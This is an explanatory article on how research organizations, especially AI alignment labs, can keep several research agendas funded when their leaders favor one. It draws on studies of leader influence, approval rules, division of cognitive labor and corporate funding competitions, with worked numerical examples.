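# How research organizations keep several agendas alive when their leaders favor one

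## What internal pluralism means and how a leader's conviction narrows it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people supervising them. It is a central part of AI safety. Safety teams at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of the work, and nonprofit laboratories, universities and government institutes do the rest.

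These groups pursue different research agendas, which are lines of work whose members share a view of the problem and of how their work would help solve it. Some researchers try to read a model's internal computations, hoping to detect deception there. Others study how people can use AI to help them judge work too difficult to check alone. Still others assume that a model may be untrustworthy and design monitoring to catch any misbehavior. Each project has a theory of change, the stated steps by which its results would make AI safer, and the step most likely to fail differs from project to project.

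Nobody knows which agenda will work. Researchers worry most about systems more capable than any they can now test, so a method can succeed on every current model and still fail on those systems. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate parts of a list of 105 technical research areas. They say uncertainty about which directions reduce risk most per dollar is one of the bottlenecks on progress. The experts rated early warning and monitoring of AI risks as especially promising, according to *Expert Survey*, the conference abstract of the same study. But these ratings are predictions, and the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

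Laboratories can't try everything on the list, partly because they run short of compute, meaning time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, from 2026, Brockman said that OpenAI had lived with compute scarcity for many years and that allocation causes the "most intense internal conversations" in the company. He was defending heavy spending on data centers at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. Senior attention is also scarce, because an experienced researcher can follow only a handful of projects closely enough to notice when one is going wrong.

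So somebody has to choose, usually the people who control jobs, money and chips. The leadership view is their belief about which agenda is most promising.

### Resources, not permission to disagree

A research organization has internal pluralism when it gives several agendas, including some its leaders doubt, enough people, money and compute for a real test.

Internal pluralism is different from freedom of speech. Suppose anyone in a lab may circulate a memo attacking the main agenda, and the director reads every memo and answers courteously but gives all the compute to the main agenda. That lab tolerates dissent but has no pluralism. Conversely, a lab with little open argument might still fund three rival teams. Pluralism requires a real test of each agenda because one with a single part-time researcher and no compute will produce no results, and leaders may then take that as evidence against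 it.

A list of agendas on a website therefore tells us very little. A better measure is the effective number of agendas, which is one divided by the sum of the squared resource shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one agenda's share of the organization's resources, written as a fraction, and the shares add up to one. N equals n when n agendas have equal shares, and 1 when one agenda has everything. Because the shares are squared, small ones have very little effect on N.

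Two labs can each truthfully list five agendas but divide their resources among them differently. The first lab's split is 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent. The squares of these shares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.32, so N is 1/0.32, or about 3.1. The second lab's split is 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5 percent. Its squares add up to 0.65, so N is about 1.5.

The measure is only as reliable as the accounting behind it. If two of the first lab's 10 percent agendas are really variants of its largest one, the shares become 70, 20 and 10 percent, and N falls from 3.1 to about 1.9 with no change in how the lab uses its resources. The choice of resource also matters, since a lab can look diverse by headcount and narrow by compute. N also doesn't measure absolute size. Five percent of a 200-person lab is ten people, while 5 percent of a 20-person lab is one.

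### Four channels

A leader can narrow an organization's research without forbidding anything. The narrowing starts with hiring. Leaders look for good judgment, and they tend to see it in candidates who share their view of the problem. And researchers who think a lab's main agenda is hopeless usually apply elsewhere.

Academic science offers some indirect evidence of this sorting. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to the subfields of eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published fewer papers in those subfields and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The working-paper version, which covers 452 deaths, puts the average increase in outsiders' papers at 8.6 percent. Outsiders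 had apparently been reluctant to challenge a field's leaders while the star was alive.

The star need not have done anything to keep outsiders away. As the complexity scientist Aaron Clauset explains in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), many people in a field are invested in a star's ideas because those ideas have allowed research to advance. A subfield is not an organization, and these stars did not employ the outsiders. The effect is probably stronger where the leader is also the employer, but the study does not measure that. It does offer some evidence in favor of strong leaders, since the star's collaborators produced less after the star died.

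Project approval is the most visible way a leader's conviction narrows the range of agendas. Suppose a leader gives agenda A a 40 percent chance of working and agenda B a 10 percent chance. Each time an A project competes with a B project for the same post, the leader picks A, and each decision is defensible. After fifty decisions B has nothing, even though the leader never thought it should get nothing. How far this goes depends on the approval rule, because a panel that needs only one enthusiast to approve a project will pass some that a majority would reject. Some gatekeeping remains even where researchers have more freedom. Those on Google DeepMind's safety team mostly choose their own topics, but they must convince a lead that the theory of change is decent.

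An approved project can still get too little compute to do its work. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured to date, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got this share. They said it received far less, through the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Leaders may not have lost faith in the agenda, since other teams also wanted the chips. But a promise of compute can offer little protection when a team still has to argue for its share every quarter.

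A leader's influence is hardest to observe when researchers propose only what they expect the leader to approve. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman told Undark that scientists "usually have way more ideas than they have time to work on". They must drop most of their ideas anyway, and the boss's likely reaction is a convenient way to choose which. Ideas dropped this way leave no rejected proposals behind, so a leader can sincerely say they have never turned down a dissenting project when nobody has dared to propose one.

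### Experiments on leader power in discussion

Psychologists have studied a process similar to this last channel on a small scale, in which team members hold back what they know because of how their leader behaves. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three experiments, of which the second has the most informative design.

In one experiment, 144 people worked in teams of three to solve a fictional murder. All three members read the same 45 clues, but eight more clues were each given to only one member, so a team was unlikely to identify the culprit unless its members shared what they knew. Before the discussion, one person in each team wrote briefly about a past experience. In about half the teams, it was a time when they had held power over someone, and in the rest it was a trip to the supermarket. In half the teams, this person also wore a name tag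 reading "LEADER".

Among teams with a named leader, nine of twelve (75 percent) found the culprit when the leader had written about shopping, and three of twelve (25 percent) did when the leader had written about power. Members estimated that leaders who had written about power took up 42 percent of the talking time, compared with 33 percent for those who had written about shopping. Teams whose leaders had written about power also learned fewer of the eight private clues, an average of 4.2 instead of 5.4. In teams without a named leader, the writing exercise made no significant difference, and 55 and 62 percent of teams succeeded in the two conditions. Tost and colleagues conclude that feeling powerful does damage when a title leads other people to defer to the person who feels it.

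The other two experiments had similar results. On a simulated Everest climb, 20 teams reached 59 percent of their goals under leaders primed to feel powerful and 76 percent under the others. In the third experiment, 38 teams had to choose the best of three candidates for a job, and some leaders' instructions included a reminder that every member had something unique to contribute. Without the reminder, no team with a power-primed leader chose correctly, compared with 56 percent of the comparison teams. The gap disappeared when the instructions included the reminder. That would be an easy remedy, but the statistical test for the reminder's effect on correct choices fell short of the usual threshold.

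There is another reason not to rely much on these numbers alone. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an internal investigation into allegations of misconduct in her research (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino says she committed no academic misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025). Many Co-Authors, an online platform, collects statements from her co-authors about where the data in their joint papers came from. Its entry for the 2013 paper, to which both co-authors responded, associates Gino with the data of all three experiments. The platform's operators do not vet the answers, and the entry is not a finding that anything was wrong with the data.

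Anderson and Balzer (1991), in *The Effects of Timing of Leaders' Opinions on Problem-Solving Groups*, ran a field experiment with 19 real teams that managed university residences. They randomly assigned leaders to give their opinion as soon as the team had heard the problem or to wait until later in the discussion. Teams whose leaders waited produced significantly more alternative solutions, and raters judged those solutions more feasible. This setting is closer to a research lab than the murder mystery is. The experiment also varied when leaders revealed their opinions, rather than how powerful they felt, which is what Tost and colleagues varied.

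*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews research on groupthink, the tendency of a group to seek agreement at the expense of critical thought. Several independent laboratory studies found that groups under directive leaders proposed fewer solutions or brought up fewer facts. In one study, however, groups whose leaders promoted a favored solution considered more alternatives. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, groups accepted the directive leader's solution while their members privately agreed with it less. A leader who hears only the public answer will overestimate how many people are convinced. Esser also reports the term "anticipatory compliance", which fits the fourth channel well. The political scientist Paul 't Hart applied it to officials in the Iran–Contra affair who acted on what they supposed President Reagan wanted.

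Firm leadership does not necessarily narrow pluralism. Peterson (1997) separates outcome directiveness, how strongly a leader pushes a favored solution, from process directiveness, how much a leader controls the way the group reaches its decision. A research director can be strict about deadlines, written proposals and the order of speaking without saying which answer they prefer.

These experiments are limited evidence about AI labs. The participants were mostly students, the discussions were short, and the laboratory tasks had known correct answers. Researchers choosing an agenda have months to think and no known answer to check against. The experiments make it plausible that groups consider fewer ideas when a leader gives an opinion early, but they don't measure how many research proposals go unwritten as a result.

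### What counts as evidence, and of what

Evidence about how organizations manage research comes in five grades. In a controlled experiment, such as Anderson and Balzer's, researchers assign people or teams to conditions at random. In a matched comparison, they compare cases that underwent a change with similar cases that did not. Azoulay and colleagues, for example, compared the subfields of star scientists who died with those of comparable stars who lived. Unnoticed differences between the two groups can still mislead. Internal records, such as budgets and logs of chip use, show what an organization did, but outsiders seldom see them. Insider testimony is easier to get but depends on memory and motive. An organization's description of itself is the weakest grade, because the people who write it also want to recruit staff and reassure the public.

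OpenAI's promise of compute involves three of these grades. The 20 percent figure was the company's description of itself. Fortune gathered insider testimony from several people who agreed with one another. The allocation logs, which would settle how much compute was provided, are internal records. The ranking is only a guide, since a complete set of such logs might well teach us more about a lab than another experiment with students.

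Keeping minority agendas alive and producing better research are separate outcomes, and evidence that a practice does one may not show that it does the other. A lab could raise its effective number of agendas from 1.5 to 3.1 by funding three bad ideas. It could also drop three agendas and make faster progress on the one that was right.

Whether flat or hierarchical teams look better depends on when their work is judged. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, estimated for more than 16 million papers what fraction of each team played a leading role. Hierarchical teams, in which that fraction is low, produced less novel work than flat teams. Their papers gathered more citations in the short term but had less influence in the long term, so a lab that judged its teams by early citations would conclude that hierarchy works. The pattern held for the same person across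 teams of the same size, which removes some rival explanations, but nobody assigned scientists to teams at random.

The result also depends on how "leader" is defined. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of the hierarchical teams that dominate East Asian science, notes that different definitions of leadership have led to opposite conclusions about hierarchy and innovation. A team becomes flatter when more people set the ideas or when more people share the management, but these two changes may not have the same effect on what the team discovers.

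## How approval rules decide which minority projects survive

A lab can fund more minority projects (those outside the agenda most of its reviewers favor) without changing any reviewer's mind, by requiring fewer approvals for each project. Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares two extreme arrangements, a hierarchy in which a project needs every reviewer's approval and a polyarchy in which it needs only one.

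Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the case of any number of reviewers. Their reviewers share the same goal, but they sometimes reject good projects and sometimes approve bad ones. Let p be the probability that one reviewer approves a given project, and suppose that n reviewers judge it independently. In a hierarchy all n must approve, so the probability of approval is p multiplied by itself n times:

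pⁿ

In a polyarchy the project fails only if all n reviewers reject it, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of approval is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Adding reviewers makes approval less likely in a hierarchy, where every reviewer must approve a project, and more likely in a polyarchy, where any one reviewer can approve it. This applies to both good and weak projects, so with more reviewers a hierarchy rejects more good projects and a polyarchy accepts more weak ones.

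### A worked example

Suppose reviewers are skeptical of minority projects. Each reviewer approves a good project with probability 0.2 and a weak one with probability 0.05. One proposal in ten is good, so 1,000 proposals include 100 good ones and 900 weak ones.

A single reviewer approves 20 of the 100 good proposals and 45 of the weak ones, so 31 percent of the projects the lab funds are good.

If any one of four independent reviewers can fund a project, a good project fails only when all four reject it. That happens with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so 59 percent of good projects get funded. So do about 19 percent of weak projects (1 − 0.95⁴). The lab funds 59 good projects and 167 weak ones, so 26 percent of its funded projects are good.

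If two reviewers must approve each proposal in turn, a good one passes with probability 0.2² = 0.04 and a weak one with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The lab funds four good projects and about two weak ones. Good projects now make up 64 percent of those it funds, but it has rejected 96 of the 100 good proposals.

If a lab approves any project that at least one of four reviewers supports, instead of relying on a single reviewer, it approves nearly three times as many good projects, but the share of approved projects that are good falls by five percentage points. The total number approved also rises from 65 to 226. If the budget covers only 65 and the lab picks them at random from the 226, it gets about 17 good ones, fewer than the single reviewer found. The any-one rule therefore helps minority projects only where the budget can grow or each project can start small.

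Sah and Stiglitz also analyzed committees, which approve a project when a set number of members do. If the lab requires two approvals out of four, it funds 18 good projects and 13 weak ones, so 59 percent of what it funds is good. The lab gets nearly as many good projects as it did with the single reviewer, and less than a third as many weak ones.

The any-one rule lets through 41 more good projects and 154 more weak ones than this committee does. Ignoring the effort of reviewing, it is the better rule if a good project is worth more than about 3.8 times what a weak one wastes. Someone who thinks a single success could prevent a disaster will put the ratio far above that, while a leader who is short of chips may put it below. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee should require more approvals when the pool of proposals is worse.

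Approval rules also differ in how much reviewing they require. In a hierarchy, the first rejection ends the review, so two reviewers in series average only about 1.07 readings per proposal. When four reviewers read in turn until one approves, the average is 3.6. A committee whose members all read at once uses four readings but causes the least delay.

These figures also depend on reviewers behaving the same way under every rule, and Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that they generally won't. A reviewer who knows that three colleagues could also fund an odd proposal may leave it to them. Members of real selection panels also talk to each other, whereas reviewers in these calculations communicate only a yes or a no.

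A permissive panel protects few minority projects if a skeptical director also has to approve them. Suppose any one of four reviewers can put a project forward, and the director then judges it independently, with the same probabilities as each reviewer. The director's review cuts the proportion of good projects that survive from 59 percent to 12 percent, which is lower than if the director had reviewed everything alone. The process is still a hierarchy when the later veto is informal, as when an approved team has to ask a skeptic for compute.

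### Reviewers who agree with the leader

This analysis assumed that reviewers judge independently, but there are good reasons to think they don't. In *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (2005), the economist Eric Van den Steen showed in a formal model that a manager with strong beliefs about the right course attracts employees with similar beliefs. He argues in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* that people also prefer colleagues who share their assumptions when results depend on making correct decisions, because they expect such colleagues to "do the right thing". A lab that picks its reviewers from this staff gets several people who tend to like and dislike the same proposals.

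A simple way to add this to the example is to assume that all reviewers reach the leader's verdict on half of the proposals and judge independently on the other half. Each reviewer individually is still as skeptical as before.

| Approval rule | Good projects that get funding, independent reviewers | Funded projects that are good, independent reviewers | Good projects that get funding, half-shared judgment | Funded projects that are good, half-shared judgment |
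|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 31% | 20% | 31% |
| Any one of four | 59% | 26% | 40% | 27% |
| Two of four | 18% | 59% | 19% | 40% |
| Two in series | 4% | 64% | 12% | 34% |

Adding three reviewers with funding power now raises the survival rate of good projects from 20 to 40 percent, only about half the earlier gain. If all four reviewers agreed on every proposal, there would be no gain, because they would fund the same projects as one reviewer alone.

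Strict approval rules also work less well when reviewers share the same judgment. Requiring a second signature raises the quality of what the lab funds from 31 to 64 percent when reviewers are independent, but it barely helps when their judgment is half shared, because the second reviewer often repeats the first one's mistake. So even a leader who cares only about keeping weak projects out has a reason to want reviewers who think differently from one another.

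A lab may therefore gain more from choosing a different reviewer than from adding a similar one. Suppose three reviewers always agree with each other and approve 20 percent of good projects. The lab adds an outsider who is more favorable to minority work and approves half of the good projects and 15 percent of the weak ones. If any one reviewer can fund a project, 60 percent of good projects get through and 26 percent of funded projects are good. Four independent skeptics would produce almost exactly the same results. But if the outsider's approval counts only when the others also approve, at most 20 percent of good projects get through.

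### Dividing effort when everyone favors the same agenda

So far the aim has been to rescue good projects that reviewers misjudge. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) gave a reason to divide effort even when nobody has misjudged anything. He imagined chemists who could use either of two methods to find the structure of a very important molecule. They all correctly agree that the first method is more promising, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

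Their mistake was to ask which method was better, when the group needed to know where one more person would help most. Suppose that an agenda with x people working on it succeeds with probability

P(1 − e^(−kx))

Here P is the agenda's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Each new person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that two agendas cannot both succeed, so the group's total chance is the sum of the two. That sum is largest when one more person would add equally to either agenda. For a group of R people, this gives the number who should work on agenda A:

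x = R/2 + ln(P_A/P_B)/(2k)

Everybody should work on A if ln(P_A/P_B) is at least kR. Otherwise, the group should split.

Suppose, as before, that a leader gives agenda A a 40 percent chance and agenda B a 10 percent chance, and that the lab has 20 researchers and k is 0.2. The formula gives 13.5 people on A, and the best whole-number split is 13 on A and 7 on B. The lab's chance of success is then about 45 percent, compared with 39 percent if all 20 work on A. The seventh person on B adds more than a fourteenth person on A would, even though the leader is no more optimistic about B than before.

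If there are six researchers and the other numbers stay the same, everybody should work on A. So whether a leader is right to concentrate on one agenda can depend on the size of the team as well as on the leader's beliefs.

Kitcher also found that ambition can help a group split its effort well between methods when nobody directs it. If the people who solve the problem share the credit, a few will prefer a less promising method with fewer competitors, and under some conditions the resulting split is close to the best one. A lab that gives credit only for contributions to the main agenda removes this incentive.

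Nobody knows P or k, which is an obvious objection to Kitcher's model. Kitcher replies that the numbers idealize ordinary judgments, such as the sense that too many people are using one method. This is a fair defense of the qualitative point, but in alignment research even the rough judgments are disputed, and the exact split of 13 and 7 can't be trusted. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticized the model, and Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes an alternative that represents research approaches as points on a landscape of unknown shape, which scientists learn about only by exploring it.

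### Temporary diversity and early lock-in

A group can stop exploring an agenda too soon. In 1954, a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Serious work on the idea did not resume until the late 1970s.

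The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this kind of lock-in in 2007 and 2010. In the simpler version, each researcher chooses between an established method that succeeds half the time and a new one that is slightly better, though the researchers are uncertain of its success rate. They use whichever method they currently believe is better and update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If everyone comes to prefer the old method, nobody tries the new one, so no more evidence about it arrives and the group stays wrong.

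Zollman compared groups where everyone sees everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each person sees only two neighbors' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were wrong more often. When a new method had an unlucky run, everyone in a connected group saw the results at once, while in a ring a few people missed them and kept testing. Researchers with strong initial beliefs protected a group in a similar way. But groups with both protections could disagree indefinitely, so Zollman recommended only transient diversity, which lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends.

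The ring's advantage over the fully connected group depends on the success rates and group size assumed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of numbers. Zollman had set the better method's success rate at 50.1 percent, against 50 percent for the other. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 percent. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12 percent of the time and the ring 100 percent, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

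Limited communication therefore helps only when the group is small, data are scarce and the methods are hard to tell apart. A team choosing between alignment agendas seems to fit that description, though Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities these simple models represent. They also point out that hiding results is an odd way to deal with scarce data. It is better to share everything and have some researchers keep testing an option that looks worse. In all the models they discussed, groups still needed temporary diversity.

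Related work suggests that having diversity matters more than how it arises. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* credits transient diversity for the success of many arrangements, including sparse networks, noisy communication and reluctance to change one's mind. By contrast, in the simulations of *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), researchers who preferred to act as their neighbors did were generally worse at reaching an accurate consensus.

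These models differ from AI safety in a way that wider simulations would not fix. Zollman's simulated researchers see a method's real success rate, with some noise, every time they use it, whereas alignment researchers cannot yet try their methods on the systems that worry them most. If the evidence that matters arrives late, the diversity of approaches will not end at the right time on its own, and someone has to decide how long to wait for it.

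### The case for a single vision

The calculations above treat the set of proposals as fixed. In a real lab, someone has to spend months developing an idea before anyone can review it, and a leader's conviction can affect whether they do.

*Visionaries, Managers, and Strategic Direction* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 2000) models a firm that can reward employees for an idea only when it carries out a project that uses the idea. Suppose that developing an idea takes a researcher effort worth 60 and earns a reward of 100 if the lab uses it. An even-handed leader uses half of all ideas, so the expected reward is 50 and nobody makes the effort. A leader known to prefer agenda A uses 90 percent of A ideas and 10 percent of B ideas. The expected reward for an A idea is then 90, so researchers on A start developing ideas.

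Researchers on B expect 10 and propose nothing. Rotemberg and Saloner show that a visionary leader may still get more innovation out of the same staff than a neutral one, even though this leaves B without proposals, if good ideas take a lot of effort and the lab cannot reward unused ones.

Sorting also has benefits. In Van den Steen's model, a manager with strong beliefs attracts people who share them, which gives the firm direction and affects both incentives and coordination. Colleagues who agree about the problem can leave decisions to each other without rearguing the premises at every meeting. As Van den Steen concludes, it may be best for a firm to hire managers with strong beliefs, even though those beliefs made the reviewers' judgments less independent.

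Whether a minority project is worth staffing also depends on the size of its team. Kitcher's first formula assumed that the first few people on an agenda are the most productive, but he doubted that this was always realistic. He also considered a curve on which progress is slow at first, speeds up once a critical mass has gathered, and then levels off. Suppose that each agenda needs 20 people to reach its full chance of success and the lab has exactly 20. Putting everyone on A gives a 40 percent chance of success, while an even split gives 25 percent. Assigning two people to B gives that agenda a 0.3 percent chance, rather than the 1 percent that would be proportional to its staff, and lowers A's chance by more than a percentage point. On these assumptions, a small minority team reduces the lab's overall chance of success.

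When an agenda needs a critical mass, no researcher gains by moving to it alone, so a group can stay stuck on one method even if a split would be better. Kitcher also concluded that a laboratory director can break this deadlock by moving many people together. Keeping several agendas alive may therefore require a leader with the authority to create a second team large enough to be useful.

Choosing a good leader matters more when authority is centralized. Sah and Stiglitz found in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986) that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized. An excellent decision-maker does a great deal of good in such a system, but an organization has to decide how much authority to give its leaders before it knows how good their judgment will be.

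### When concentration wins and when division does

A lab should concentrate on its favorite agenda if it cannot bring a second one up to a workable scale, or if the favorite is so far ahead that adding another person to it would still achieve more than putting a first person on a different agenda. As the lab grows, extra people eventually add little to the favorite, and the argument for a second agenda gets stronger. Compute may also have a minimum scale, so a lab with enough people for three agendas might only have enough chips for one.

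The risk of concentrating on one agenda also depends on how soon its failure would become visible. If that would take only a few months and staff could easily move, the decision is easy to reverse and the motivation it brings is worth having. Concentrating early is much more dangerous if failure would become visible only in much more capable systems, after the people who understood the alternatives have left.

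Kitcher's argument concerns a community, so a small lab can reasonably put everything into one agenda if other labs are seriously pursuing the rest. But leaders of different labs read the same papers and hire from the same pool, so their judgments may be correlated, much like those of reviewers inside one lab, and they may all neglect the same agendas. A lab may also have models or internal data that outsiders cannot use, so nobody else can run tests that depend on them.

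A lab can concentrate approval at one stage and divide it at another. Rotemberg and Saloner found that a firm with a visionary chief executive may earn still more if objective managers decide which projects to investigate, even though they sometimes depart from the firm's strategy. In the approval example, suppose any one of four independent reviewers can approve a small pilot, and a second reviewer then uses the results to approve 70 percent of the surviving good projects and 10 percent of the weak ones. The lab then fully funds 41 percent of all good projects, and 71 percent of the projects it fully funds are good. It has to pay for 226 pilots per 1,000 proposals, so the pilots must be cheap. The second reviewer also has to judge the pilots by their results. If a director ignores the results and decides on prior conviction, the share of good projects that are fully funded falls back to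 12 percent.

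## Bottom-up proposals and the panels that judge them

An approval rule can save a minority project only after somebody has proposed it. Many organizations therefore invite bottom-up proposals, projects suggested by the researchers who would carry them out. Outsiders rarely learn what happens to these proposals, because companies seldom keep good records of rejected ideas and share them even less often.

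Krieger and Nanda (2021), in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, followed an internal competition at one of the world's largest pharmaceutical companies, from the call for proposals to the choice of winners. The company had started the program in 2017 because its leaders thought their scientists were too quick to reject risky ideas. Most of the scientists came from academic labs, where people admire a colleague who can find the flaw in a proposal.

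### From 165 applications to four winners

The call went to research staff in more than 20 offices and encouraged ideas that would not fit the company's normal funding routes. Applicants were typically teams of three to five scientists, who at first had to send only a short description. The company received 165 applications. Program staff removed 105 that they considered unworkable or a poor fit, then invited 55 teams to write full proposals. After some teams merged, 51 proposals went to peer review.

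The reviewers were 146 of the company's own scientists, matched to proposals by discipline. Between four and seven of them read each proposal, and they wrote 299 reviews in all. They gave each proposal a score from 1 to 5 on five criteria, which had different weights:

- **Transformational potential (weight 3):** the idea is creative and could open up new directions of research.
- **Feasibility (weight 2):** there is a credible path to carrying it out, even if nobody has proved that it works.
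- **Team (weight 2):** the applicants have the right expertise and contacts.
- **Breadth of applicability (weight 1):** the result would be valuable to the company and meet a medical need.
- **Timescale to first prototype (weight 1):** the plan fits into 18 months.

About 25 senior scientists and program leaders then met twice to discuss the proposals. They saw the scores but did not have to follow them, and they picked twelve teams. In August 2020 each team gave a ten-minute pitch by video and took questions from eight company leaders and one outside academic. This panel chose four winners, which received about $2 million each on average and had 18 months to work on their ideas.

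An applicant's chance of winning was therefore 2.4 percent, or about 8 percent for a team that reached peer review. Researchers in Rotemberg and Saloner's model would not develop an idea at those odds unless the prize were worth many times the effort. The company dealt with this by making the first application short and the prize large. Winners received the full prize, which included time away from their usual teams, mentors, legal and technical support, and access to technology across the company. In an AI lab, a winning team might still have to apply to executives for compute.

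### How evaluators divided the money

The company invited all of its research staff to watch the pitches, and Krieger and Nanda ran an experiment with the audience. Participants scored each project on the five criteria right after its presentation, before the panel's questions began. The sessions had 141 participants in total, but probably about 105 different people, since some attended more than one. They gave 503 evaluations, each consisting of one person's scores for one project.

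The pitches came in three sessions of four projects. At the end of a session, participants could also divide 100 hypothetical dollars among its four projects, and 61 of them did. The survey displayed each person's own weighted scores above the sliders, so nobody had to remember them. Krieger and Nanda could then compare the money a project received from each person with the amount that the same person's scores predicted:

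predicted amount = $100 × (project's weighted score) / (sum of the four weighted scores)

A project with the same score as its three rivals would get $25. But people exaggerated the differences between projects. A project predicted to get a dollar more than another received about $4.50 more. They may just be polite when they score colleagues and blunter when they hand out money. Politeness doesn't explain, though, why a project also moved at least one place in a person's ranking in about 45 percent of cases.

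The projects that received less than predicted tended to be those that a person had rated highly for transformational potential but poorly for feasibility or timescale. Krieger and Nanda estimate that a project with a 5 for transformational potential and a 1 for timescale received $9.50 less than predicted, or 38 percent of the $25 average.

Three made-up projects with identical weighted averages illustrate the effect. The first is ambitious and hard to carry out. Its weighted scores add up to (3 × 5) + (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) + (1 × 5) + (1 × 2) = 36, and the weights add up to 9, so its average is 4.0. The second scores 4 on everything, and the third is easy to carry out but less exciting. Both also average 4.0.

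| | Ambitious project | Even project | Safe project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformational potential (×3) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Feasibility (×2) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Team (×2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth (×1) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Timescale (×1) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Weighted average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rough amount implied by the timescale estimate | $18 | $25 | $30 |
| Average if all criteria counted equally | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

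The dollar amounts are based only on Krieger and Nanda's estimate for the gap between transformational potential and timescale, about $2.40 per point. The three projects score the same under the company's own weights, but the ambitious one gets the least money.

The last row suggests a simpler explanation than a dislike of uneven projects. An evaluator who ignored the weights and counted every criterion equally would rank the three in the same order. *Scoring and Funding Breakthrough Ideas* (Krieger, Nanda and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the study, similarly says that evaluators gave more importance to execution than the company's weights did. If reviewers dislike any visible weakness, a lab could ask them to judge strengths separately, but if they disagree with the weights, the lab's leaders have to decide whose priorities should count.

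The reviewers may also have been right. The money ran out after 18 months, so a project that could not reach a prototype by then might have produced nothing. Krieger and Nanda have no data on the outcomes of the winning or rejected projects, so their study cannot show whether the penalty made the choices worse. The evidence for the penalty is also limited, because the dollars were hypothetical, more than half of the participants skipped the allocation, and all the data come from twelve projects at one company. The estimates for transformational potential against feasibility or timescale are statistically significant by the usual test, but those for unevenness in general are not always significant.

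The real panel seems to have been more open to ambitious ideas than the audience was. Three of its four winners were among the audience's top four. The audience ranked the other winner ninth of twelve overall but third for transformational potential. This is only one decision, but it suggests that ambitious ideas may be more at risk before they reach the final panel. The scientists in the audience resemble the people who write proposals and review them in the earlier rounds. If those people discount ambitious projects, many such projects will never reach a panel willing to fund them.

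### Novelty and overloaded panels

*Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) covers a longer record of real funding decisions. Its data include all 556 research applications that employees of an engineering consultancy submitted between 2006 and 2008. Any employee could apply, and the firm called its system "bottom-up". Eight panels, each with a chair and at least three other members, funded 244 applications in full, 186 in part and 126 not at all.

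Criscuolo and colleagues drew up a list of 574 keywords from employees' descriptions of their own skills. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in those descriptions. The share of requested money that a project received rose with novelty up to about 26 percent, then fell. About 39 percent of the proposals were more novel than that.

This measure comes fairly close to describing a minority agenda, since it captures distance from what the firm's own people already do. But an old agenda that a lab has tried and lost faith in would not count as novel, though its supporters may have just as much trouble getting it funded.

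Panels with a heavy workload were less willing to fund the most novel projects. An average meeting covered 44 proposals of various kinds, and the busiest covered 118. *The biases that keep good R&D projects from getting funded* (Dahlander, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2017), a summary for managers, reports that panels judging 30 proposals funded three times as many highly novel ones as panels judging more than 60. The proposals averaged about 1,300 characters, so panels probably had less trouble reading them than thinking about unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar projects need more discussion than familiar ones, and a chair with forty items left will want to cut it short.

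Evidence on when panel members discussed each application supports this account. Criscuolo and colleagues had this information for the panel that handled almost half of the applications, and found that novel projects did worse toward the end of a meeting. Workloads were not assigned at random, however, so busy meetings may have differed from quiet ones in other ways. The analysis does account for the most obvious alternative explanation, which is how much money a panel had left.

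Partial funding deserves some suspicion, because it can be a polite way to end an argument and may leave a project too small for a real test. Criscuolo and colleagues open their article with a scene they composed from interviews, company records and a meeting they attended. A panel argues about an unusual hospital project until the chair, running late, proposes to fund it at 30 percent, and everyone nods. A partial award does make sense when it pays for a first study that will show whether the rest is worth doing.

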